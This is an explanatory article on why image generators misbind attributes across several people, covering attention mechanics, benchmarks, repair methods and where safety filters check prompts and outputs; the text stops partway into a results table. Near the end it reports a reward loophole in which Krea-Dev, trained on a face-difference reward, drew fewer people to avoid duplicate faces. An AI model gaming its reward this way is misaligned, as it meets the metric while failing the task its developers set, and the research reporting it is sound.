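# Why pictures of several people are harder for image generators and their safety filters

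## What a generator must get right when a picture contains several people

A text-to-image generator is an AI model that turns a written request into a picture. People now make 4 billion images a week with one company's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

Suppose a user asks for an elderly woman in a red coat beside a tall young man with a beard. The request has two subjects, which are the people or objects the generator should depict. Each subject has attributes, which are properties such as gender, age, build, hair, clothing or expression. The woman has three (female, elderly, red coat) and the man has four (male, young, tall, bearded). The generator must give each attribute to the subject the user meant it for, which is called attribute binding. A picture of an elderly bearded man in a red coat beside a tall young woman would include all seven attributes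 but still be wrong.

A generator can get a picture of two people wrong in several ways. The crudest is omission, as when the man is missing and the woman stands alone. In a swap, the two people exchange attributes, so the man looks old and the woman looks young. In leakage, one person's attribute also appears on the other, fully or partly, so that both wear red coats or the man's jacket has a red collar. Swaps and leakage are both misbinding, the general term for an attribute appearing on the wrong subject. Blending affects the whole figure, so that one generated person resembles both intended people. In drift, a subject loses an attribute without taking anything from the other person, as when the woman's coat is grey and nothing else in the picture is red.

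Most of this vocabulary predates the interest in pictures of people. Feng, He and colleagues (2022), in *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, sorted the mistakes of Stable Diffusion, then the leading open generator, into leakage, interchanged attributes and missing objects. For example, when they requested a brown bench in front of a white building, the bench came out white and the building brown. They also had annotators check pictures of two objects in two different colours. Both objects appeared in 34.5% of the pictures, and both appeared in the right colours in 19.2%. Omission was therefore the main problem in 2022, since about two thirds of the pictures lacked at least one of the objects, while a little over half of the rest had the right colours.

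These failures can also occur together. In *MIBE*, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) for scenes with two to eight subjects, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that when a generator leaves out a person, that person's suit, tie or facial features can appear on someone still in the picture. Counting the people would reveal the omission but not the transferred clothing or features.

To name an error correctly, you have to know where the trait came from, which is hard for some traits. A red coat on the young man has one obvious source. But if the woman comes out young, her youth may have leaked from the man beside her, or the model may produce young women unless pushed hard the other way, which would be drift. You can't tell which from a single picture. "Tall" is hard to check for a different reason. The man's height shows mainly by comparison with the woman, so cropping the picture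 to show only him removes most of the evidence.

### From words to a picture

Generation starts with a text encoder, which splits the request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning in context. Two common types are CLIP, which learned from pairs of pictures and captions, and T5, a language model. CLIP-style encoders commonly accept at most 77 tokens, and some T5-style ones at most 512. *MultiBind* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of misbinding between people, excludes several open generators because of these limits, since its requests describe two to four people in detail and average 474 words. A user who describes four people carefully can exceed the limit without noticing.

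Prompt length is only part of the problem. CLIP also loses much of the sentence structure that ties an adjective to its noun, so some recent generators use T5 alongside it. According to *ORCA* (2026), which proposes a different way to train image models, generators still give attributes to the wrong objects and get the number of objects wrong in crowded scenes.

The steps after the encoder depend on the type of generator. Diffusion models start with random noise. At each step, a neural network estimates how much of the current state is noise and the program subtracts that estimate, leaving a picture after a few dozen steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a small, compressed version of the image, then uses a decoder to expand the result to full size. The words influence every step through attention, an operation in which each part of the image draws weighted information from words or from other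 parts of the image. The woman and the man therefore take shape at the same time, in the same image, from the same list of encoded words.

Autoregressive models instead build the picture in sequence from image tokens, which are small coded units of visual content. They predict each token from the request and the tokens so far, much as a language model continues a sentence. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey of how generators handle combined instructions, gives the Parti model as its example. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* calls GPT-4o, which accepts text, sound, images and video, an "autoregressive omni model". The company's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) adds that image generation is built into that model, unlike the earlier DALL·E 3 series. Outsiders often have less information about newer commercial systems.

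Neither procedure, in its plain form, keeps a separate record for each person, such as an entry for a woman that lists her red coat. The link between the woman and the coat has to survive both the encoding of the sentence and the generation of the picture.

### What reference images add

Words describe a type of person. A reference image, which the user supplies along with the request, shows a particular one: this elderly woman, with this face. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, describe the two usual ways of using such pictures. Systems like GPT-Image-2 take one or more references together with an instruction and need no extra training, but they have to work out afresh, for every request, what each person looks like and which picture belongs to which part of the text. The alternative is to train a small add-on to the model for each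 person. A group picture then needs several add-ons inside the same model, where they can interact and mix identities. (Ren and colleagues work at Phota Labs, which sells a third approach, so their description of the field is safer to lean on than their ranking of it.)

When a generator is given a reference picture of each person, some of a person's attributes should come from the text and others from the picture. In MultiBind, pose and expression should follow the text, while the face and general appearance should match the reference. The generator must follow the instructions for each person, keep everything else from that person's picture, and add nothing from anyone else's instructions or picture. As examples of errors, Tian and colleagues describe a jacket meant for one person appearing on another and a smile appearing on the wrong face.

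References also make it possible to measure some failures that people would otherwise judge by eye. Face-recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers, and the similarity between two lists roughly measures how alike the faces are. Drift lowers a generated face's similarity to its own reference, while misbinding and blending raise its similarity to someone else's.

A generator can be good at preserving individual faces but bad at keeping them from blending, or the reverse. In MultiBind, Seedream 4.5 failed to preserve the right face for only 12.1% of people, yet 53.7% of its pictures contained at least one blended face. HunyuanImage 3.0 had blending in 15.8% of pictures, but 45.6% of its faces had drifted. Tian and colleagues warn against giving it credit for the low blending figure. A face that no longer looks like anyone in particular is unlikely to look like two people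 at once.

### Why larger groups go wrong more often

Every kind of failure becomes more likely as a picture includes more subjects. *SIGMA-GEN* (Saha, Krs and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with ten subjects in one scene, GPT-Image left out a dog, while Google's Nano Banana produced an attractive picture in which a hot-dog cart, a hot air balloon and a castle no longer matched their references. These are single examples from researchers presenting a rival method, but there are two quite different reasons to expect more failures with more subjects.

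One reason pictures of several people go wrong more often is that each additional person is another chance for a mistake. Suppose a generator gets any given person right with probability p, regardless of who else is in the picture, and that errors are independent. Then it gets all n people right with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.95, this is 90% for two people, 81% for four and 66% for eight. The probability falls even though the generator draws each person as well as it would in a portrait and doesn't transfer features from one person to another.

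There can also be interference, where one person's presence makes the generator less likely to draw another person correctly. It draws the woman correctly in 95 pictures out of 100 when she is alone, and in 85 out of 100 when the man stands next to her.

Misbinding is always a form of interference, because it requires a second person for an attribute to come from or go to. But interference from crowding can also cause drift. A face in a group of eight occupies fewer pixels than a face in a portrait, and Ren and colleagues list small subjects among the conditions that weaken likeness, separately from scenes with several subjects.

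Vatsa and colleagues offer a way to put a number on interference. They divide the actual rate of complete success by the rate one would predict by multiplying the separate success rates together:

ρ = actual joint success / product of the separate success rates

The ratio ρ divides the rate at which a generator gets all the parts right together by the rate expected if they failed independently. A value of 1 means that the parts do fail independently, and anything below 1 means that they interfere with each other. In their hypothetical example, a generator handles counting, spatial relations and negation correctly 70% of the time each. Independence predicts 34.3% for all three together, so if the real figure is about 20%, ρ is about 0.58. These numbers don't measure how well generators depict people, but the same ratio applies to pictures of several people, with the product of each person's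 solo success rate in the denominator.

Without those solo rates, a score for whole pictures can't be used to separate accumulation from interference. Suppose two generators both get 66% of eight-person pictures entirely right. The first has p = 0.95 for a person alone and the same rate for each person in a group. The second has p = 0.99 alone, which would give 92% for eight people, but the rate for each person drops to 0.95 when the others are present, so its ρ is about 0.72. Better binding could improve only the second generator.

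Real scores have the same ambiguity. In *MIBE*, the best generator met all three criteria (everyone present, everyone looking right, everyone doing the right thing) in 28.1% of images, counting only those where both human raters agreed. A generator that got each of five subjects right 78% of the time, with no interference between them, would score about the same. Chen and colleagues wrote requests with eight subjects and cut them down to six, four and two to keep the topic the same. But each pair of subjects they removed took its relations with it (who holds what, who stands behind whom), so a lower score for eight subjects than for two reflects both more people and more relations.

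Estimating p from the group pictures can also hide binding errors. Suppose a generator never errs on a person alone, and in pictures of two people it swaps their coats 5% of the time and makes no other mistake. Each person is right in 95% of pictures. The whole picture is also right 95% of the time, more than the 90% that p² predicts, because each swap makes both people wrong. The generator therefore seems to do better than it would if its errors were independent, even though every error is a binding error. So the baseline has to come from pictures of one person, and someone has to check each person in the group separately.

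Tian and colleagues do the second of these. Each of their test cases comes from a real photograph, which the generator has to reconstruct from references and text. They measure how similar each generated person is to every real person in the photograph, and then subtract how similar the real people already were to one another:

Δ(i, j) = similarity(generated i, real j) − similarity(real i, real j)

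The subtraction keeps an existing resemblance, such as that between two sisters, from counting as blending. When i and j are the same person, a strongly negative Δ means that person has lost their own features. When they are different people, a positive Δ means person i has moved towards person j. This separates loss from crossing very well. It doesn't fully separate accumulation from interference, because every MultiBind picture has at least two people and there is no error rate for pictures of one person to compare with. Drift could therefore reflect the generator's ordinary error rate or the effect of crowding.

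Scoring each person separately can reveal unexpected changes. In *Cross-Person Identity Change Under Source-Coupled Multi-Human Generation*, Al-Edreesi, Al-Gaphari and colleagues (2026) regenerated 119 two-person pictures with UniPortrait, a system for putting particular people into a scene. When they supplied a reference for only one person, the other person's facial similarity fell by 0.57 on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This is not so surprising, because the system no longer had that person's portrait. But similarity also fell by 0.24 for the person whose reference they did supply. With both references, the scores were 0.51 and 0.16 higher, respectively, than with one. Interference between the two people may explain this, but several internal settings also change with the number of references. The underlying model is also old (Stable Diffusion 1.5), and Al-Edreesi and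 colleagues make no claim about the cause.

### Where a safety filter can act

Commercial generators have safety filters, which are classifiers or models that check a request or a picture against a content policy and can block it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the three points where a filter can be applied. A language model checks the request before it reaches the image generator. A second model then checks the generator's inputs, including any images the user has uploaded. It considers the images and the request together because a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding instruction may produce a harmful edit when combined. The same model checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

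Binding matters for safety filters because a check on the prompt covers only what the user asked for. If the generator gives an attribute to the wrong person, only a check on the finished picture can catch it.

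## How attributes cross from one person to another inside the model

The link between the elderly woman and her red coat can be lost at several stages between the request and the picture, and researchers have proposed a cause at nearly every stage. Some causes follow from the model's arithmetic. Others are inferred from a handful of attention maps, which show how strongly each part of an image draws on each word or on other parts of the image, and a few are guesses. Most of the experiments used coloured shapes, objects or animals, so applying their results to people requires a further inference.

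### What the text encoder records

Researchers suspected the text encoder early on. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 generated pictures from a CLIP vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the picture should contain. It did worse than a comparable model, GLIDE, when asked for two cubes in two colours. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper on DALL·E 2, suggests this is because a CLIP vector doesn't explicitly tie attributes to objects. The evidence for this hypothesis was a few sample pictures.

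CLIP's training makes the hypothesis plausible. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and when the wrong captions describe unrelated scenes, knowing which words each caption contains is enough to pick the right one. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP a harder choice between two captions for a picture, one correct and one with the attributes swapped (for example, an orange square and a blue triangle versus a blue square and an orange triangle). On three sets of computer-generated scenes, CLIP chose correctly 56%, 51% and 50% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

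Results like these gave CLIP its reputation as a "bag of words" model, one that registers which words occur but not how they fit together. But CLIP's text vector does record which attribute belongs to which object, and the information is lost when CLIP compares text with pictures. For each object, Koishigarina and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read that object's attribute from the text vector alone. It was right at least 99% of the time, even for combinations it had never seen, where guessing would score 12% to 25%. The comparison with guessing overstates the result, though, because the same kind of classifier reached 85% on a text encoder that the researchers had deliberately trained to ignore pairings.

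One way to test whether an image generator can use this information is to give a diffusion model a noisy version of an existing picture and see which of two captions helps it remove the noise better. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports that diffusion models tested this way misbind attributes less often than a CLIP model does in all seven categories tried, so they evidently recover some of the information that CLIP's own matching loses.

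Stable Diffusion receives a vector for every token rather than a single summary vector. CLIP builds these vectors from left to right, so each can reflect only its own token and the ones before it. In "an elderly woman in a red coat beside a tall young man with a beard", the vector for "woman" therefore contains nothing about the coat, while the vector for "man" can pick up "elderly" and "red". This follows from the design, but how much harm it does has to be measured.

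Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024), in *Magnet*, tested which text vectors carry colour information into the image. CLIP's training directly optimises only the vector at the end of the text, and Stable Diffusion fills the unused part of its 77-token limit with copies of the end marker. The researchers removed the colour from some vectors and left it in others. For unusual requests such as a black sheep or a blue apple, the colour disappeared from the picture when they removed it from the end marker and the padding. Removing it only from the noun had less effect. This is direct evidence, though from only a few examples, that some colour information reaches the image through vectors that belong to no particular object. The further claim that padding causes leakage rests on attention maps. In a request with a bird and a car, the two nouns drew attention from separate areas of the image, but the padding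 vectors drew it from both.

An image generator also needs word order to match attributes to objects reliably. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small generators from scratch on pictures of two coloured shapes. One version received the words with no information about their order. For that model, "red square above blue circle" and "blue square above red circle" are the same input, so it can't distinguish them however long it trains. It produced the right colours in 90% of pictures and the right shapes in 86%, but put the right colours on the right shapes in only 42%. With word order restored, that last figure rose to about 86%.

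### What language-model encoders changed

T5 processes the whole sentence in both directions and keeps the parts of a request fairly separate. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Follow the Flow*. They encoded a full request, kept the vectors for one item, replaced the rest with blanks and generated a picture from the result. In 89% of 15,950 pairs of items, one item left no trace in the other's picture. For example, the word "dog" from "a green dog" produced a dog with no green in it.

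This should mostly keep the descriptions of the woman and the man apart. It also means that "green" and "dog" can reach the generator as separate pieces, which the generator then has to join. A better encoder may therefore move the binding problem to the generator instead of solving it.

In the remaining 11% of pairs, one item did affect another. This figure is rough because an AI model judged the pictures, and it agreed with people in 81% of the cases checked. "A pool by a table" became a pool table. In an example with people, "a businesswoman on a runway" produced a fashion runway and "a businessman on a runway" produced an airport runway. The encoded word "runway" alone, taken from each request, produced the same two places. Kaplan and colleagues also collected 110 requests in which the generator had misread an ambiguous word despite clear context. In 93% of them, the misreading was already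 present in the word's own vector, so the encoder is a demonstrated cause of this kind of error. But "old" and "young" aren't ambiguous the way "bat" is, so the result may not carry over to them.

Changing the encoder isn't enough by itself. *Infinity and Beyond* (Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues, 2025) compared six generators and found that PixArt-α, which uses T5, bound colours less reliably than SDXL, which uses CLIP. But PixArt-α is much smaller, at 0.6 billion parameters against 3.5 billion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder.

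### How attention mixes the words

Most remedies for leakage assume that the fault lies in attention, as *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. In many diffusion models, the words enter the image through cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The model divides the image into patches and computes a row of numbers, called a query, from each patch's current state. These queries are the rows of Q. K and V each have one row per token of the request. A token's row in K, its key, determines which patches it matches, and its row in V, its value, is the information it passes on. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a score for each pair of patch and token. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key, keeps the scores from growing just because the rows are long. The softmax function then turns each patch's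 scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the patch receives the weighted average of the tokens' values.

Take a patch on the elderly woman's cheek and consider only the words "old" and "young". Suppose that their scores, after the division by √d, are 2.0 and 1.6. The weight for "old" is

e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.6) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 4.95) ≈ 0.60

which leaves 0.40 for "young". Her cheek receives a mixture with a large share of the man's youth in it. If the scores are 4.0 and 1.0, the weights become 0.95 and 0.05, and very little of "young" gets through.

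The percentages depend only on the difference between the scores. "Old" must score about 4.6 higher than "young" to push "young" below 1%, and no finite lead brings it to zero. But a 60:40 mixture doesn't necessarily make the woman look middle-aged, because the values are long lists of numbers and the model repeats the operation in many layers and at every step. Later rounds can correct the mixture or exaggerate it.

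The formula also gives one reason why larger groups could suffer more interference. Suppose the right age word scores 3.0 higher than every rival, and each extra person adds one rival. The right word then gets 95% of the weight with two people, 87% with four and 74% with eight. The patch matches its own word as well as before, but more rivals take a share of the weight. *CoBind* (Chen, Caldwell and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the parts of a request as competing for limited attention, but it doesn't yet give the results of its experiments.

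The derivation above shows that close scores produce mixtures, but it takes evidence to show that scores are close in real generators. They can be close because the words are related. *MIFO* (2025), which presents a method for learning several subjects from one picture, includes attention maps in which two related words both have high weights in both subjects' regions. *MIFO* attributes this to the similarity of the words' keys.

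Scores can also be close because the patches are alike. In *Be Yourself*, Dahary, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) plotted the queries of patches from two animals in Stable Diffusion, first in separate pictures and then in a joint one. The queries for a hamster and a squirrel were mixed even in separate pictures. In the joint picture, the squirrel lost its distinctive ears and got the hamster's pink feet. The queries for a kitten and a puppy overlapped only slightly in separate pictures but became mixed in the joint one, where the puppy had raised ears and a triangular nose. This pattern fits the explanation well, but it is a correlation in a few examples. Two human faces are probably at least as alike as a hamster and a squirrel, which would make people a hard case.

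Two subjects can be similar in texture even when they differ in meaning. A lizard and a piece of fruit had separate queries in most layers but overlapping ones in the layer with the finest detail, which Dahary and colleagues attribute to their similar textures. By the same logic, two people in knitted jumpers could exchange a pattern even if their faces stayed distinct.

### Copying from one part of the image to another

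Attention also connects patches of the image to each other, using the same formula but with keys and values from other patches instead of words. A patch on the young man's cheek takes the most information from the patches that match it best, which include those on his other cheek and may include those on the woman's.

This copying helps the model give a face two matching eyes and light the whole scene from the same side. But the model has no built-in boundary to keep one person's features from affecting another's. In a picture of a crab and a frog, Dahary and colleagues marked patches on the eyes and legs of one animal and found that those patches took information from the same body parts of the other. The two animals came out with a crab-like colour and a frog's toe pads.

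Two people should therefore interfere with each other more than a person and a chair would, because an eye has a close counterpart on another face but nothing similar on a chair. This is a prediction from the mechanism, supported by evidence from pictures of animals, but the difference between people and furniture has not been measured here.

*Improving Multi-Subject Consistency in Open-Domain Image Generation with Isolation and Reposition Attention* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this copying in scenes from illustrated stories by comparing the average attention a subject's patches gave to a patch of another subject and to a patch of background. With two subjects, the other subject got 13% to 15% more attention than the background (the paper gives two slightly different background figures). With three subjects, the difference was 36%. In an extreme case of blending, one of the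 paper's pictures merged a man and a pirate into a single figure, half one and half the other.

He and colleagues call these numbers strong evidence that subjects attract each other. Distance, which the comparison doesn't hold constant, is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. Their measurements show that patches draw more on their neighbours than on distant parts of the image, and other people usually stand closer than the far corners of the background. If distance matters, people who hug or stand shoulder to shoulder should exchange more information than people at opposite edges of the picture.

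Systems that keep characters consistent across several pictures can make the copying worse. They let each picture draw on patches from the others, so a character has more look-alikes to copy from. *Storybooth* (2025) found that this sharing increased leakage between a dog and a cat. *MultiCompose* (2026) combines several known subjects in one scene. Attributes crossed between the subjects when the researchers switched off the part that suppresses attention from one subject to another.

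### Joint attention in newer diffusion models

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX merge these two kinds of attention by putting text tokens and image patches in one sequence, where each can draw on all the others. Because patches can now influence words, the vectors for "woman" and "man" keep changing while the picture takes shape. This creates more ways for attributes to get mixed up, and also more ways for the model to correct the mixing.

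The newer design has made ordinary binding errors rarer, but similar subjects remain difficult. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing MMDiT-Based Text-to-Image Models for Similar Subject Generation*, report that Stable Diffusion 3's success rates on such requests can fall below 20%. They examined the model's attention maps at the fifth of 28 steps. The network has 24 blocks, which process the image one after another. For "a frog and a bench", the maps separated the two subjects from the fifth block onwards. For a bear and a panda, the subjects became distinct only in blocks 9 to 12. By then the earlier blocks had added mixed information to the image, and the result was two pandas.

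Other failures looked different in the maps. Stable Diffusion 3 combines two text encoders, CLIP and T5, and in one picture their tokens for "cat" pointed to different places. In a picture of a duck and a goose, the encoders agreed, but the words for both birds pointed to the same place. These are single examples, and the maps alone can't show that the disagreement caused the error. They do suggest that the model can fail to keep subjects separate within the first fifth of the generation process, long before any face is visible.

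Studies disagree about which connections matter most. Dahary and colleagues concluded from the older Stable Diffusion models that leakage through words and leakage between patches reinforce each other, so blocking one isn't enough. *DeLeaker* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2025) changed the two kinds of connection separately in FLUX, using pictures of animals whose features had already leaked into each other. Strengthening the links between each animal's word and its own patches produced 90% as many major improvements as the full method. Weakening the links between the two animals' patches produced only 26% as many, and removing that change from the full method made almost no difference.

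Ventura and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem is how the model matches words to the image, not copying within the image. That may be true of FLUX, but the two changes they tested weren't equally strong. They cut all links from one animal's patches to the other's word, but only the unusually strong links between patches, in order to preserve poses and shared actions. The weak effect of the second change therefore doesn't prove that links between patches are unimportant.

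The small generators that Wang and colleagues trained show one way binding can succeed. In one version, each word had a fixed vector of random numbers, so the encoder couldn't help with binding, and the network developed its own procedure. One attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer) read words such as "above" and marked the part of the image where the first shape should go. A later head then delivered the right shape to that area. Disabling the first head cut position accuracy from 67% to 33%, which shows that it was helping to position the shapes.

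With T5 as the encoder, the network took a shortcut and read most of the information it needed from the vector of the last shape word. This shortcut was sensitive to wording, and adding "the" before the second object reduced correct positions from 81% to 50%, though colours stayed on the right shapes. In pictures of people, a position error can also be a binding error. If the user asks for a hat on "the man on the left" and the model swaps left and right, the wrong man gets the hat.

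The shortcut also complicates the finding about the green dog. Hiding the colour words from Wang and colleagues' T5 model did little harm, so the vectors for the shape words must have contained the colour information. But in FLUX, the noun alone produced no green. Both networks received T5 vectors, but they seem to have learned to use different parts of them. A study of the encoder alone therefore can't show how a generator will use its output.

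### Sequential generation

Models that build a picture in sequence can also have this problem, because they may not finish one person before starting the next. If the model works row by row, two people standing side by side take shape together, because each row crosses both of them. A sequential model also normally keeps the tokens it has already produced, so an early error stays in the picture and influences everything after it.

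The Infinity models instead predict a coarse version of the whole picture, then finer and finer ones. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, bound attributes best of the six generators that Shahabadi and colleagues compared. They suggest this is "possibly" because each stage builds on structure that is already visible.

That remains a conjecture. The generators also differed in size, encoder and training, and on one of the two benchmarks the smaller Infinity model only matched FLUX at binding colours. The larger Infinity model did better than the smaller one with the same method and type of encoder, so size explains at least some of its lead.

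### Captions and familiar combinations

A generator can learn who has which attribute only if its training data contains that information, and many captions leave it out. "A couple at the beach" omits both people's ages, clothes and hair, and a caption that mentions a red coat may not specify whose it is. In their survey, Vatsa and colleagues blame captions that seldom describe structured scenes in detail, along with strong expectations about which things occur together. They take this explanation from earlier work without testing it. They also suggest that models are likely to merge subjects in larger groups because training pictures typically contain no more than two, but they didn't test this either.

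Familiar combinations can cause misbinding even when attention works perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when training pictures show a grandmother beside a young man and one of them wears a leather jacket, it is the young man nine times out of ten. A user asks for the jacket on the grandmother, and the wording triples the odds of that version from 1:9 to 3:9. The model still puts the jacket on the young man three times out of four. This happens without any leak between patches or words, because the request shifts the odds too little to outweigh what the model learned in training.

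The best evidence for this cause comes from tests with colours and objects. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* traces part of the misbinding in its tests to learned pairings of colours and objects, and this part reversed when the pictures broke the usual pairings. When the model reconstructed a picture, the requested colour distorted the wrong object, and the distortion disappeared when the colour word was left out of the request. On natural photographs, the errors were concentrated in the noisy early steps. Zhuang and colleagues found a similar preference in CLIP, whose vectors changed unevenly when a colour was unusual for the object. Both results show that models have such preferences, but showing that the training data produced them would require changing the data and training again.

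The experiments with small generators suggest that better captions could help. Wang and colleagues used captions that described simple scenes exactly, except that some colour words were left out at random, and the best models put the right colours on the right shapes in more than 80% of pictures. That result also counts against the strongest claim in Vatsa and colleagues' survey, that continuous attention is fundamentally unsuited to discrete logic. Softmax weights never reach zero, but a network can still learn to make the unwanted ones small enough to have little effect. Even with clear captions, binding took longer to learn than colours or shapes, so a model trained on vague captions would have to learn the slower skill from less information.

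### What closed models keep out of reach

Every experiment described here that read an attention map or replaced a vector needed access to a model's internals. Outsiders don't have that access to GPT-Image-1.5, Seedream 4.5 or Nano Banana. They can send a request and study the picture, but they can't see the weights, attention scores, word vectors or full set of training captions. OpenAI describes GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive, but that is a broad type of model, and nobody outside the company can check from the pictures how it keeps track of each person.

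Outputs can narrow down the possible causes of a mix-up. Kaplan and colleagues found that Nano Banana made the same sort of mistakes with ambiguous words as the open models. Tian and colleagues found that Seedream 4.5 often preserved a face from a reference image but gave it to the wrong person, so the information had not been lost. But the finished picture would look the same whether the error came from the encoding of the request, from attention or from a familiar combination of attributes.

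## What happens when researchers intervene on the suspected causes

Changing one part of a generator can help researchers narrow down the cause of misbinding. If misbinding becomes rarer, that part was probably contributing to it. But the change might instead compensate for a fault elsewhere, as glasses correct blurred vision without changing the eye. The evidence is most convincing when researchers keep everything else the same.

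### Steering attention during generation

The first repairs adjusted the model's attention during image generation without changing its weights. Attend-and-Excite (2023) strengthened the image's response to each subject's word to stop subjects from going missing. SynGen (2023) used the grammar of the request to pair each noun with its adjectives, then aligned the attention maps within each pair. Bounded Attention, which Dahary and colleagues proposed for cases like the hamster and the squirrel, kept each subject's patches from drawing on the other subject's patches and words. These repairs target different failures. As Chen and colleagues point out in the *CoBind* paper, strong attention to a word doesn't ensure that an attribute goes to the right subject, so a repair could stop subjects from going missing without making their attributes any more accurate.

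CoBind adds a schedule for its corrections. It turns the request into a graph that links "elderly" to "woman" and "bearded" to "man". For roughly the first 30% of the steps, it corrects where the subjects are. From then until about 70%, it pulls each attribute's attention towards its own subject and away from the others, and after that it makes no corrections. If binding happens in the middle of the process, applying all the corrections at every step should work less well, and the paper includes a plan to test this. But the July 2026 version is still a protocol. The scores in its tables aren't evidence yet, because according to the text the improvements "will be added after the experiments are completed", and much of the discussion covers what different results would mean.

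One weakness Chen and colleagues list is that CoBind has no separate record for each individual. It therefore has trouble with two subjects of the same kind, such as a red dog and a blue dog, whose attention maps may merge early on. A request for two women would pose the same problem.

### Keeping each reference picture to its own region

*MultiHuman-Testbench* (Borse, Choi and colleagues, 2025) changed the attention in OmniGen, an open image generator that handles the text, the reference pictures and the emerging image as one sequence. Partway through generation, the method outlines each half-formed person and measures how strongly attention links each reference picture to each outline. It then uses Hungarian matching to pair references with outlines one to one, so that the total strength of the links is as high as possible. From then on, the model blocks attention from each reference picture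 to everyone else's region. The modified version, MH-OmniGen, needs no extra training.

The researchers tested the method on their own benchmark of 1,800 requests for one to five people. Average facial similarity to the references rose from 49.4 to 54.5, where 100 would be a perfect match. The share of pictures with the right number of people stayed at about 60%, and the quality score, which comes from a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, stayed at about 26. Because the method changes only attention, the rise in similarity is fairly direct evidence that attention between references and the wrong regions had been harming likeness.

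A stricter block might have produced a larger gain. As printed in the paper, the formula stops a reference picture from drawing on the wrong person's region, but still lets the patches in that region draw on every reference picture.

The similarity score can detect blended, missing or unrecognisable faces, but it can't detect a clean swap. It pairs reference faces with generated faces in whatever way gives the highest total, and a reference with no partner counts as zero. Suppose a user supplies portraits of a woman and a man and asks for her to cook while he plays the piano. If the generator puts her face on the pianist and his on the cook, the score doesn't change.

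The same team later published results by group size. Similarity rose from 60.8 to 65.3 for two people and from 52.3 to 60.4 for three, but only from 35.2 to 38.0 for five. Keeping references apart can't improve the likeness of someone missing from the picture, and with five people, both versions drew the right number only about a fifth of the time.

In a second test, *MultiHuman-Testbench* added the matching step to IR-Diffusion, a method by He and colleagues that already isolates subjects from one another. Similarity rose from 27.6 to 33.3, while the count and the quality score barely changed. This suggests that isolation works better once each region has been matched to a person. In this version, though, face-recognition software both chose the pairs and scored the results.

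### Planning positions before drawing

Most generators set people's positions and appearance at the same time. *Ar2Can* (Borse, Pham and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. A planning model turns the request into a box for each face, and a program pastes each reference face into its box on a blank canvas. A second model, built on the image editor Flux-Kontext, then draws the scene from the canvas and the request.

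A plan wasn't enough without further training. Given the canvas but no further training, Flux-Kontext scored 14.5 for facial similarity on MultiHuman-Testbench. After training, it scored 68.2 with the same planner. The share of pictures with the right number of people rose from 80.7% to 86.9%, and the quality score rose from 29.2 to 30.8.

The training used reinforcement learning. The model draws 21 pictures for the same request, a program scores each one, and the weights are adjusted to make pictures like the above-average ones more likely. Part of the score depends on binding, which the program checks by matching the planned positions to the detected faces with the smallest total distance, then comparing each face with the reference meant for its position. A picture with the woman and the man in each other's places therefore gets a low score even if both faces are perfect.

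It is hard to say how much of the gain came from training, because *MultiHuman-Testbench* lists Flux-Kontext with boxes at 39.2, not 14.5. The two papers share a benchmark and several authors, so the difference probably comes from how the model received the boxes and faces. From a baseline of 39.2, the improvement would be 29 points instead of 54.

A cleaner experiment is to change the planner but keep the trained drawing model. When Borse and colleagues used plans from GPT-4o, every plan had the right number of boxes, but facial similarity was 57.2, compared with 67.6 for one of their own planners. Fewer of the finished pictures had the right number of people, 78.6% compared with 90.2%. They attribute this to GPT-4o producing nearly the same layout for every request. But they measure variety by the distance between the boxes' centres, so crowded faces would explain the result equally well.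 In either case, a poor layout made the faces less accurate, even with the same drawing model and references.

Borse and colleagues report that even the full system gives less control over each person's expression and pose when an image has more than three people, though they say clothing and hairstyles still follow the request.

### Rewarding different faces

When a request names several people without describing their faces, generators often draw the same face more than once. In *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation*, Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reduce this duplication. They applied their method, DISCO, to two open generators, Flux-Dev and Krea-Dev, training them on 30,000 written requests for two to seven people and no real photographs. They tested the generators on 1,200 new requests. For Flux-Dev, the share of pictures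 without duplicate faces rose from 48.2% to 98.6%, the share with the right number of people rose from 70.8% to 92.4%, and the quality score rose from 31.7 to 33.4. By comparison, 85.1% of GPT-Image-1's pictures had no duplicate faces.

A low number of duplicate faces can be misleading unless it is reported with how accurately the model follows the requested number of people, because a picture with only one face can't contain a duplicate. Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, had the fewest duplicates of the untrained open models but was also the worst at drawing the right number of people.

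The same loophole appeared during training. The reward for different faces within a picture was

reward = 1 − similarity of the two most alike faces

A group of seven contains 21 pairs of faces and a group of five contains only 10, so leaving out two people removes more than half the chances of a close match. When trained with this reward alone, Krea-Dev did draw the right number of people less often. The table shows the results as the researchers added the other parts of the training.

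| Training of Krea-Dev | Right number of people | No duplicates within a picture | Different faces across all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 45.8% | 50.6% |
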